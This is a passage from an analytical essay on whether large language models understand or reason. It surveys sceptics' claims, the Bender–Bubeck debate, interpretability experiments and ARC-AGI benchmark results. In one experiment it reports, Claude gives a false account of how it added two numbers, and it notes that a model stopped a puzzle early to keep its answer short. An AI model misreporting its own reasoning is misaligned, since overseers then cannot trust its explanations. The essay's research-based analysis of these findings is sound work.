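| Frozen-knowledge | It cannot truly change its beliefs | A model that accepts new evidence and keeps it | Dead | Refuted as an impossibility, though memory is still a practical limit |
| Teleological | It has no real goals | Persistent steering towards an outcome | Ill | Refuted, unless goals must be "its own" in some further sense |
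| Social-normative | It cannot answer for what it says | No test score, but perhaps a change in law or custom | Caged and unkillable | Open, and partly a decision for society |
| Spiritual | It lacks something no computation can supply, such as a soul | Nothing it could do | Unkillable | Beyond the reach of any test |

Manheim is right to reject the Markovian claim, but he gives a bad reason. In a Markov chain, the next step depends only on the current state. An LLM fits that definition if the state is all the text it can take in at once, but so does any computer with limited memory, so fitting the definition puts no useful limit on what a system can do. But an LLM does not work from a table of counts. With 50,000 possible tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ sequences of just ten, and nearly all are absent from the training text. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic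 parrots*, add that some models can follow the rules of invented languages that go against familiar word patterns, though they don't take this as proof of humanlike understanding.

Manheim cites expert-level mathematics as evidence against the optimization-artifact claim. Models' performance in mathematics does refute the view that training can produce only shallow tricks. But computers can check mathematical answers, so developers can train models on enormous numbers of checked problems. Success in mathematics is therefore much weaker evidence about fields where checking is slow or impossible.

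"Ill or dead" goes further than Manheim's discussion of the unreasoning claim. He admits that the claim could still hold for someone who thinks reasoning requires a particular internal process. Marcus requires explicit symbols and rules, which researchers can look for. Manheim notes that people who refuse to name any process are now making the spiritual claim instead.

He rejects the frozen-knowledge claim mainly because models learn within a conversation. If a user says that a shop has moved, the model will use the new address. But without a saved note, it may well give the old address the next day. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if that person reliably consults it. If they are right, software around the model that saves notes would solve the problem without any change to the model.

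The teleological claim would be good news for safety researchers if it were true. But AI agents already work towards a goal for hours and change their plans when something fails, which is enough to make them dangerous wherever the goal came from.

Manheim concedes that serious critics don't hold the spiritual view. He also makes the category too broad by including consciousness along with souls. Searle, for example, thought understanding depended on the biology of the brain, which is a claim about the physical world.

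The taxonomy's largest gap is that it has no row for grounding, even though Bender and Koller's argument depended on grounding and newer training methods are directly relevant to it. Bender has replied that the phrase was never a hypothesis, in which case the phrase would not belong in the table at all.

### Bender and Bubeck

Bender and Sébastien Bubeck had the same evidence when they debated in March 2025. According to the Computer History Museum, Bubeck said that models had moved within a couple of years from secondary-school mathematics to problems that no human can solve alone. Bender said that the claim that models understand was extraordinary and needed extraordinary evidence.

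Bubeck's standard was to probe the system in conversation, which is close to Turing's oral exam. He called understanding "in the eye of the beholder" and suggested that people might do better to ask whether a chatbot had helped them understand something than whether the chatbot itself understood. Bender's standard was closer to Harnad's. On her view, probing a system in conversation cannot show that it understands, because the questioner supplies the meaning.

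The moderator, Eliza Strickland, brought up ARC, a set of puzzles meant to measure progress towards general intelligence. Bender answered that we measure people's understanding with licensing and academic exams, not benchmarks. Bubeck agreed to some extent.

An exam is also only a sample of questions, so Bender needs a reason to trust it for people, and she has a fairly good one. Examiners know a lot about how people learn, and a student who can add 34,957 and 70,764 can almost certainly count apples. Nobody can assume the same of a machine that learned in a different way. That difference is a reason to test the machine on more tasks, including counting apples, but it doesn't show that the machine would fail them.

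Bubeck ended by saying that understanding is a continuum and that LLMs are both parrot and spark. That view suits a skill that comes in degrees, but it is harder to apply to accountability, since either somebody has to answer for a mistake or nobody does.

### Banning the words

Some of this disagreement may be about what words mean. In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers retells William James's story of a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to stay on the opposite side from him. People who agree about every movement can still disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel.

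Chalmers's test bans the disputed word and asks the parties to look for a sentence without it that they still disagree about. Resolving that disagreement must also settle at least part of the original dispute. If they find such a sentence, the dispute has some substance, and otherwise it is probably verbal. The ban should also cover close synonyms, so here it includes "think", "reason" and "know" as well as "intelligent" and "understand".

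Several disagreements are left:

- **Reliability.** Will LLMs cope with situations unlike their training, or fail in ways that nobody can predict?
- **Progress.** Will more computing power and training keep adding abilities, or do developers need a different design?
- **Control.** Will agents pursue their tasks by means that nobody wanted?
- **Responsibility.** Who answers for an error, and can a company blame its software?
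- **Use.** Should hospitals, schools and courts refuse these tools, even when the tools perform well?

Not everyone's dispute over the banned words involves all of these. If Marcus became convinced that LLMs were reliable in new situations, he would have to give up much of his case that they cannot reason. Bender could accept the same evidence and still deny that LLMs understand, because she defines understanding differently. Chalmers finds the same pattern in arguments about free will, which can be verbal between one pair of philosophers and substantive between another.

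He also suggests giving each definition its own label. Intelligence₁ could be Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction and steering, and intelligence₂ the ability to recover what a speaker means. Intelligence₃ could be how efficiently a system learns new skills, which is the AI researcher François Chollet's definition. Yudkowsky could then argue that a system with a lot of intelligence₁ is dangerous, and Bender could deny that LLMs have intelligence₂, without either taking a position on the other's claim.

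Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that calling a dispute merely verbal amounts to saying that people should stop having it. That would be premature here, since words can matter even when people agree on the facts. Chalmers gives the examples of "torture" and "terrorism", labels that change how people treat an act. The word "intelligent" affects investment and trust, so Bender has a practical reason to dispute its use.

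Chalmers allows for one kind of exception, a word that expresses an idea so basic that no other words can replace it, as "good" perhaps does. Banning such a word would leave people unable to state a real disagreement. Someone who thinks that understanding is partly a felt experience could argue that "understand" is one of these words. Without it, she could only point to the difference between hearing a sentence in her own language and hearing one in a language she has never learned.

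## What controlled experiments show about how the models work

An LLM's ability to handle an unfamiliar problem depends on what it learned in training. A program that has learned how a city's streets connect can find a way around a closed road, while one that has learned only common sequences of turns may get lost. Both might give perfect directions when every road is open, so researchers have to look inside the model or test it on problems where the two would behave differently.

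### Othello without a board

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues looked inside a small network they had trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, such as "A4". They gave it no rules and no picture of the board. Othello players turn over any row of the opponent's discs that they trap between two of their own, so which moves are legal depends on the colours of the discs, which the lists never state. There are far too many possible games for the network to memorise. After training on about 20 million games of random legal moves, it proposed an illegal move about once in 10,000 tries.

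Li and colleagues then trained a second program, called a probe, to read the colour of each square from the network's internal numbers. The probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so they edited the internal numbers until the probe read one disc as a different colour. The network switched to moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced that board.

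Neel Nanda and colleagues followed this up in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They could read the board with a much simpler probe if they asked which discs belonged to the player about to move, instead of which were black. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Mistral. Yuan and Søgaard matched the models' internal features to the board with up to 99 per cent accuracy, without using labelled boards.

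Realists often cite the Othello experiment because the network's training data didn't describe a board. Critics can reply that a list of moves fully determines the position on the board, while a text leaves out most of the world it describes. Researchers who analyzed the original network in 2024 also found that it computed the position largely through many narrow rules, each covering a few squares, rather than one general procedure.

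### Rhymes and sums in Claude

In March 2025 Anthropic published similar work on a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers broke the model's activity down into "features", patterns that each respond to a recognisable idea such as rabbits. They traced how the features influenced one another and checked the results by switching features on and off.

Researchers asked Claude for a couplet that began with a line about a man grabbing a carrot, and Claude ended the second line with "rabbit". The model's internal feature for "rabbit" was active before Claude had written any of that line. When the researchers suppressed this feature, Claude ended the line with "habit". When they activated the feature for "green" instead, Claude wrote a different line that ended in "green". So a model that produces one token at a time can choose a word well in advance and write towards it.

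The researchers found two processes running in parallel when Claude added 36 and 59. One estimated that the answer was near 92, and the other determined that the last digit must be 5, because 6 and 9 add up to 15. Together these give 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one, as people learn to do at school.

Critics can cite the sum as evidence for their view, because Claude's explanation of its method was false and presumably came from the way people write about addition. But Claude didn't just retrieve a stored answer, since each part of its actual method works for many other sums. The two examples may not be typical, because the researchers could satisfactorily explain what the model did for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

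### Good predictions from a bad map

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and a probe could usually identify the junction the taxi had reached. By the standards of the Othello work, the networks seem to have learned a map of the streets.

Vafa and colleagues used a stricter test, which required that two routes to the same junction allow exactly the same onward journeys. The network they had trained on shortest routes met this requirement only about one time in ten. When they drew the map that its directions implied, many of the streets did not exist, and some would have needed flyovers. When they forced the network off its chosen route at 1 per cent of turns, the share of journeys it completed legally fell from nearly all to about two-thirds.

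A network trained on random routes did far better, presumably because those routes included streets that a sensible driver would avoid. Likewise, an Othello network trained on random games passed Vafa's tests, while one trained on championship games failed.

In 2025 Vafa and others tried planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly, and then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. Newton's law gives that force as

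F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The formula that best matched the network's answers looked nothing like this, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. Kepler also described orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them, so this is not a uniquely mechanical failing.

These networks were small and were trained on only one kind of data, so we can't infer from the results what a leading chatbot has learned about Manhattan or gravity. But the results do weaken Sutskever's argument, which Yudkowsky uses, that learning to predict text means learning the processes that produced it. A network may learn only as much about those processes as it needs to predict its training data.

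### Defining a concept and using it

Vafa also worked on *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), a study led by Marina Mancoridis that tested chatbots people actually used. Its name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to apply them. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed an ABAB poem with a word that didn't rhyme.

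The models defined concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. After each correct definition, the model had to say whether various cases were examples of the concept. The models got about 28 per cent of these judgements wrong, which is a failure score of 0.55 on a scale where guessing scores 1.

Students also recite definitions they can't use. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a short exam can test people's understanding because they misunderstand things in a limited number of familiar ways. If models misunderstand things in other ways, the same exam may not detect their misunderstandings. This supports Bender's doubts about test scores, although the models in the study date from 2024 and early 2025.

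Small changes to a familiar question can expose a similar gap. In one test of whether children can follow other people's beliefs, someone finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the child has to say what that person thinks is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that Tomer Ullman changed the test in 2023 by making the bag transparent. GPT-3.5 had passed the original test, but it often failed to account for the fact that the person could now see the popcorn.

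Memorised wording can't be the whole explanation. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 new stories about false beliefs, written by an assistant who didn't know his hypothesis, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Another group later found that many of the errors on Ullman's versions disappeared if the prompt stated that people can see what is inside a transparent bag. Those models seem to have been worse at inferring what people can see than at reasoning about what they believe, which is roughly what LeCun would expect of a system that learned from text.

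### *The Illusion of Thinking*

The Apple paper that Marcus likes to cite caused the biggest argument of all. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, wanted problems whose difficulty they could raise one notch at a time, with a program to check every move. They chose four puzzles:

- **Tower of Hanoi**, the puzzle with the discs and pegs.
- **Checker Jumping**, in which red and blue pieces on a line swap sides by sliding or jumping.
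- **River Crossing**, in which actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless her own is there too.
- **Blocks World**, in which the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On the easiest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored close to zero on the hardest. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to fall sharply at seven or eight discs. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. As the puzzles neared the size at which the reasoning models failed, the models wrote fewer reasoning steps, although they had plenty of room for more. When Shojaee and colleagues gave them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi, they still failed at about the same point.

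In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, Marcus pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957. He conceded that many people fail with eight discs, but said people invented computers to do this kind of tedious work. The programmer Simon Willison replied that he didn't care whether LLMs would lead to AGI, and that they were already useful to him whether or not they could solve such puzzles.

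#### The objections

Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), most of which Claude wrote. Lawsen pointed out that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had used a three-person boat and scored the models as failing when they didn't solve those impossible puzzles.

He also argued that long answers wouldn't fit. At about ten tokens a move, a model limited to 64,000 tokens runs out of room at 12 or 13 discs. Lawsen admitted that most models had failed well before that, and suggested that they were choosing to stop early. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

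Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and all Tower of Hanoi puzzles above 12 discs. But they pointed out that the eight-disc puzzle takes 255 moves, and the first wrong move came at around move 40. A model that makes an illegal move that early hasn't run out of room to write its answer. They also said the program is so well known that the models had probably seen it in training.

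Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested both objections on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking for a few moves at a time removed the problem of length, but the model still struggled with about eight discs or more. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving discs back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule. Lawsen's arithmetic on River Crossing was right, and the results also supported his wider objection. Gemini reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

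#### Planning or execution

A model may make mistakes in carrying out a task even when it has the right method. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a long list of short words, each with a number, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total of the numbers. Without written reasoning, even the best open model they tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. With reasoning, GPT-5 could complete over 2,100 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet 432.

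If a model gets each step right with probability p and never corrects itself, it has an even chance of completing

H = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

steps without a mistake. That is 69 steps at 99 per cent accuracy and 693 at 99.9 per cent. This is LeCun's calculation about accumulating errors turned round, and it gives a reason for optimism, since a small gain in accuracy allows a much longer task. Real models are less tidy. Sinha and colleagues found that those without reasoning became more error-prone after seeing their own mistakes.

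Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different formula for accuracy, a:

a = P(E₁² + … + E_q² < τ²)

Here q is the number of ways in which the answer can plausibly go wrong. Each E is a random error, centred on zero, whose typical size grows in proportion to the length of the task. The answer is right if the combined error stays below the threshold τ. So accuracy stays near 100 per cent for short tasks and drops as tasks get longer, with no change in how the model works. The formula fitted most of the results from 200,000 prompts on eight tasks, including Tower of Hanoi, but failed completely on one task. Netrapalli works for Google DeepMind, which makes two of the three models tested.

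If small slips are the problem, checking each step should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used 20 discs, which take 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move at a time, polled the model repeatedly and accepted a move only when it was k votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability p and has only one tempting wrong answer, the vote picks the right move with probability

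1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With 99 per cent accuracy and a required lead of four votes, voting picks the wrong move about once in 100 million moves. The system completed the puzzle without an error, using fairly small models. But people had divided the task into steps beforehand, so the result is evidence about execution, not planning.

#### Newer models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) still found the collapse when they tested models on nine kinds of puzzle. The models included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than half past some threshold. Doing better on one kind of puzzle didn't carry over to others.

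Utsho and colleagues reason that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests pattern-matching. This inference is weak because each extra disc in Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves. A system that followed the algorithm but made a mistake once in 1,000 moves on average would solve the puzzle 88 per cent of the time with seven discs, 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with 12.

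But slips don't explain everything in the Apple results. Claude made more than 100 correct moves with 10 discs, yet went wrong before move 50 with 12. It almost always solved five-disc puzzles, which take 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing puzzles that take 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. If they're right, models reason better about familiar problems, which is close to what Marcus has said since 1998.

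### Languages that nobody speaks

In September 2026 Zimmerman and colleagues tested a precise version of the parrot claim. The "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis", as they call it, holds that patterns such as surface-level syntax and which tokens occur together can explain everything an LLM does. They described invented languages to several models, with instructions that could only be followed by writing very improbable text. They gave no examples of correct output, and searches of several large training collections found no sign of the languages. For every task, they collected 50 answers each from GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model without instruction training, and Qwen with and without written reasoning.

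In one task, researchers gave the models a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. In one version of the prompt, they asked for an ordinary English story. In another, they said that the pairs were the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in it. A system that only echoed its prompt would use the pairs about equally often in both stories. In GPT-4o's typical answer, the listed pairs made up 0.2 per cent of all letter pairs in the English story and 57 per cent in the invented language. Llama barely used them in either.

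In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each real one. When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar pairs.

The translation tasks were much harder. In one, the ending "-qw" marked the past tense in the first language and the future in the second, and a correct answer had to satisfy about 15 such rules. In the hardest, the answer could not share any characters with the prompt. Qwen with reasoning typically scored 0.65 for similarity to the right answer, where 1 is a perfect match, and occasionally got it exactly right. GPT-4o scored 0.06, and OLMo and Llama scored zero.

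Even a few exact answers refute the strong hypothesis. The low scores suggest that the models depend heavily on familiar forms even when they follow a rule. Zimmerman and colleagues draw both conclusions. Critics can say that they never held so strong a view, although the 2021 definition of a parrot, which includes the phrase "haphazardly stitching together", comes fairly close.

### Refuted, weakened and out of reach

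The claim that LLMs only recombine surface patterns is false. But the taxi and orbit networks predicted very accurately without a sound model of streets or forces, so capability realists need more than accurate predictions on familiar cases to show that a system understands a subject.

The evidence has weakened two broader claims without refuting them. The first is that LLMs fail on long problems because they can't reason. Errors of execution account for much of the collapse. The second is that a model that applies a rule in one setting will apply it in others. Potemkin Understanding and the River Crossing results are good reasons not to assume this about LLMs, though people routinely assume it about each other. Newer models may well have fixed these particular failures, but that wouldn't show whether they had become consistent in general.

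None of these experiments can show whether a model means anything by what it writes, in Bender and Koller's sense, or whether it could take responsibility for a mistake. The feature for "rabbit" helps explain how Claude found its rhyme, but a critic can accept that explanation and still argue that the word meant something only to the reader.

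## Why benchmark scores have not settled the question

Most public arguments about how good the newest LLMs are rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. The ARC-AGI series is the best example here because its designer, François Chollet, is sceptical about scaling. As recently as 2025, he wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization". He wanted puzzles that would be easy for people and hard for LLMs. LLM-based systems now get nearly full marks on them, and people still disagree about what that means.

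### Chollet's definition and his puzzles

Chollet thinks skill alone is a bad measure of intelligence, because developers can buy skill with more training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Leaving out some weights, his formula is an average, over many tasks, of

generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is how far a task goes beyond what the learner has already encountered. Priors are what the learner knew at the start, and experience is what it has seen since. If a student who already spoke Spanish learns Portuguese in 100 hours, and another student takes 1,000 hours to reach the same level, the first may not be the better learner.

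The first ARC-AGI puzzles used small coloured grids. In one, the examples show green outlines on a black background, and the solutions fill every completely enclosed area with yellow. The test-taker then has to colour in a new grid the same way. People need about 30 seconds on average. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, and each has its own rule, so memorising one answer doesn't help with the next.

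*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best scores on the earlier ARC-AGI-1 benchmark stayed around 34 per cent between 2020 and early 2024, even though developers scaled up LLMs more than 10,000-fold. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet responded that everyone's intuitions about AI would need updating (quoted in Willison, 2024).

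Chollet had by then co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. In March 2025 the foundation released ARC-AGI-2, a set of harder grid puzzles that take people about five minutes each. A year later it released ARC-AGI-3, a set of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and must work out what a handful of controls do and what counts as winning. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

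A player's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how many actions they take, because someone who understands a game wastes fewer moves. The foundation tested the games on about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who completed it. A system scores 100 per cent if it completes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Latest score |
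|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | Infer a rule from a few grids | 3% (o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn a game without instructions | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Answer expert questions | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |
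| Remote Labor Index | Complete paid freelance projects | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026) |

### What Chollet makes of the results

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra mastered ARC-AGI-3 in about six months, which surprised Chollet. In a Hacker News discussion that intenex started, another user quotes him as saying that he had expected a leading model to take about a year, depending on how directly companies targeted the benchmark. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that he now expects AGI sooner than he did before.

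His foundation was also wrong to expect that AI systems, even if they finished the games, would need far more exploration than people. On the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls this a step change in what leading models can do, but does not claim that the model is AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and the foundation had said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

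Chollet can still say that he was right about pretraining. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) credits the earlier progress to models that reason during the test and reports that LLMs without this ability still did poorly on even the 2019 puzzles. A realist can answer that a reasoning model is an LLM with further training, and that it matters little which stage of training produced the progress. The paper also claims that AI reasoning, unlike human reasoning, is tied to knowledge of the subject, which is now hard to reconcile with a model that learns strange games in fewer moves than people do.

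How efficient the model is also depends on what one counts. GPT-6 Astra was economical with moves, but running it on the adapted setup cost about $19,000. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per game attempted, not counting bonuses, so the same money would have bought nearly 1,500 human attempts, far more than the number of games in the test.

### Expert questions and paid work

Humanity's Last Exam is closer to a university examination. One sample question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Long Phan and colleagues, who published the exam in 2025, rejected most questions that the leading models at the time could answer, which partly explains the first score of 8 per cent. The later score of 74.2 per cent, from Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable 5.2, is for a model that could use software tools, so the two scores are not strictly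 comparable, though the rise is still very large. But the exam rewards knowledge that a model may have picked up in training, and Chollet designed his puzzles to exclude such knowledge.

For the Remote Labor Index, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as animating an advertisement or drawing up plans for a building. Judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. A critic of AI can take this score seriously without thinking that it has anything to do with understanding, because people want to know whether AI can do these projects. Fable 5.2 scored 97.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how quickly a system learns a closed game, but it still failed on most of the freelance projects.

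### Leaks and practice

If a test question and its answer appear in the training data, a model can answer correctly from memory. Keeping the questions hidden deals with this quite well. ARC Prize bases its official scores on unpublished puzzles and games. When it announced its verification programme, it said that a panel of outside academics would audit the process and that five AI companies would sponsor the next test. The sponsorship is one reason to want outside auditors.

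Keeping a benchmark's questions hidden doesn't stop a company from training its model on similar ones. A developer can use a model to generate thousands of grid puzzles and solve them, check the solutions by computer, and train on the successful reasoning. Chollet's foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps unintentionally. It noticed that Google's Gemini 3, which received the puzzles as grids of numbers, referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are the colours ARC uses, but the foundation's prompt had not mentioned colours or ARC.

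Chollet's definition measures intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, so practice before the test matters a great deal. ARC-AGI-3 counts experience only from the start of a game. If a model had played a million similar games in training, it would be much less efficient than its score suggests. Nobody outside the companies knows how much practice their models had, so Chollet's definition supports Bender's call for companies to disclose their training data. The human baseline also reflects practice, since many of the 500 volunteers must have grown up with video games.

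A new kind of test does more than new questions of a familiar kind to ease the suspicion that models have practised, but only for a while. The ARC Prize Foundation tried to make each ARC-AGI-3 game different from the others by checking whether a single program that solved two games could be at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate programs. Models scored almost nothing when the test came out, but once companies have had months to prepare, people can again suspect that scores reflect practice.

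### The same model with a better memory

The software around a model also affects its score. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports scores on both setups for several models, and ARC Prize lists the adapted score for Fable 5.2.

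| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Even the ranking depends on the setup, with Claude ahead on the standard one and GPT ahead on the adapted one. When GPT-6 Astra showed a similar gap in September, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* treated it as a reason to discount the headline score. This seems too harsh, because the adapted setup gives the model no information about the games, and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would also play badly. The standard setup is better for comparing models, while the adapted one is better for finding out what a finished product can do.

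Low scores can mislead in the same way. In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, which The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* took as a sign that it lacked the "fluid" intelligence needed for new problems. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) then reported that the score tripled when two memory features were turned on, so part of what had looked like a lack of intelligence was a lack of memory. With those features on, Sol also completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

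Other setups give models much more help. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues made models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With this help, models that had scored very badly reached about 99 per cent on the public games. But the researchers had supplied a method for investigating an unknown world, and devising such a method is much of what the test is supposed to measure. When a game scored below 80, they also reran it with another model or setting and kept the higher score.

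### Does the test measure intelligence?

Even if no questions had leaked, nobody had practised for the test, and everyone agreed on the setup, a benchmark might not measure the property that people say it measures. This is the problem of construct validity. An employer, for example, may learn little about who writes well from a fair spelling test.

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Deborah Raji, Emily Bender and colleagues argue that a finite set of tasks can no more stand for general ability than a museum can contain everything in the world. The title comes from a children's book in which Grover, the Sesame Street character, visits a museum that supposedly does. They would keep benchmarks for particular, well-defined jobs. For *Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Andrew Bean and colleagues, 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks. Only about 16 per cent came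 with statistical tests to show whether differences between models were more than chance. Many were meant to measure abstract qualities, such as reasoning, that have no agreed definition.

Chollet does define intelligence, but his puzzles may be too narrow to test for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC-AGI could be measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. An example from Faisal supports this. In the 2026 competition, a network trained from scratch with only 76 million adjustable numbers, tiny by current standards, scored 35.7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. That is about twelve times what o3 scored in 2025, even though o3 could also write essays and programs.

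A correct answer can also come from the wrong rule. In 2025, Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues asked models to explain how they had solved simple ARC-style puzzles. The best model, o3, was about as accurate as people when it received the grids as text, but it relied more often than they did on superficial features, such as the numbers that stood for the colours. Asking for the rule as well as the answer is a good start, but explanations can be wrong too, as Claude's false account of how it adds numbers shows. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (August 2026), Mitchell was still arguing for better ways to measure machine cognition.

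Defenders of ARC can point out that it was useful for prediction, since its scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and such models later transformed programming. This is evidence that the puzzles measure more than skill at solving them. But combining more tests doesn't produce one agreed measure. Pixel Magazine reports that Epoch AI's index of more than 50 benchmarks put GPT-6 Astra clearly first, while another firm's index had it level with OpenAI's previous model and behind one of Anthropic's.

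### How much a result should change someone's mind

People can disagree strongly at first and still be led to the same conclusion by evidence, provided they agree about what the evidence means. Write O for the odds that a system is intelligent. After a test result, the new odds should be

O′ = O × P(result if intelligent) / P(result if not)

A doubter might put the chance that a system is intelligent at 10 per cent, or odds of 1 to 9, and a believer might put it at 90 per cent, or 9 to 1. If both think a certain high score is ten times more likely if the system is intelligent than if it is not, two such results multiply each person's odds by 100. The doubter's odds become 100 to 9, or about 92 per cent, and the believer's become 900 to 1, or about 99.9 per cent. They started 80 percentage points apart and now nearly agree.

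A doubter may think a high score is equally likely whether or not the system is genuinely intelligent. She then multiplies her odds by one after each test, so her estimate stays at 10 per cent however many tests the system passes. Her arithmetic is correct, but she and the believer disagree about what the test is evidence of, and another high score can't resolve that.

Whether the doubter is reasonable depends on her grounds. If "intelligent" means having communicative intent, we learn very little from a maze with guards. If she thinks any company can get a high score by practising on similar puzzles, the result is weak evidence, and people can investigate how much practice there was. The second result may also add less than the first if practice could explain both. If she considers the second result only twice as likely if the model is intelligent as if it is not, her confidence that it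 is intelligent ends up at 69 per cent instead of 92.

A doubter who counts failures as evidence against intelligence must also count passes as evidence for it. A commenter on The Algorithmic Bridge argues that ARC-AGI exists to refute claims of human-level intelligence, so a score of 100 per cent would be irrelevant. Suppose that an intelligent system would pass 99 per cent of the time and an unintelligent one half the time. If the doubter starts out thinking there is a 10 per cent chance that a system is intelligent, a failure should lower her estimate to about 0.2 per cent, while a pass should raise it only to 18 per cent. The commenter is right that failing can be much stronger evidence than passing, but passing is still evidence. Bender and Koller printed GPT-2's wrong sums as evidence in 2020, so they would also have to count right ones at least a little in a model's favour.

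Believers have the same obligation. Suppose one expects an intelligent system to pass a test 90 per cent of the time and an unintelligent one 9 per cent. She can multiply her odds that a system is intelligent by ten if it passes, but if it fails, her confidence should fall from 90 per cent to about 50. Few enthusiasts seem to have lost that much confidence in July, when Sol scored 7.8 per cent. The memory problem would have been a good reason not to, but they would have needed to know about it before OpenAI published its explanation.

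### Moved goalposts

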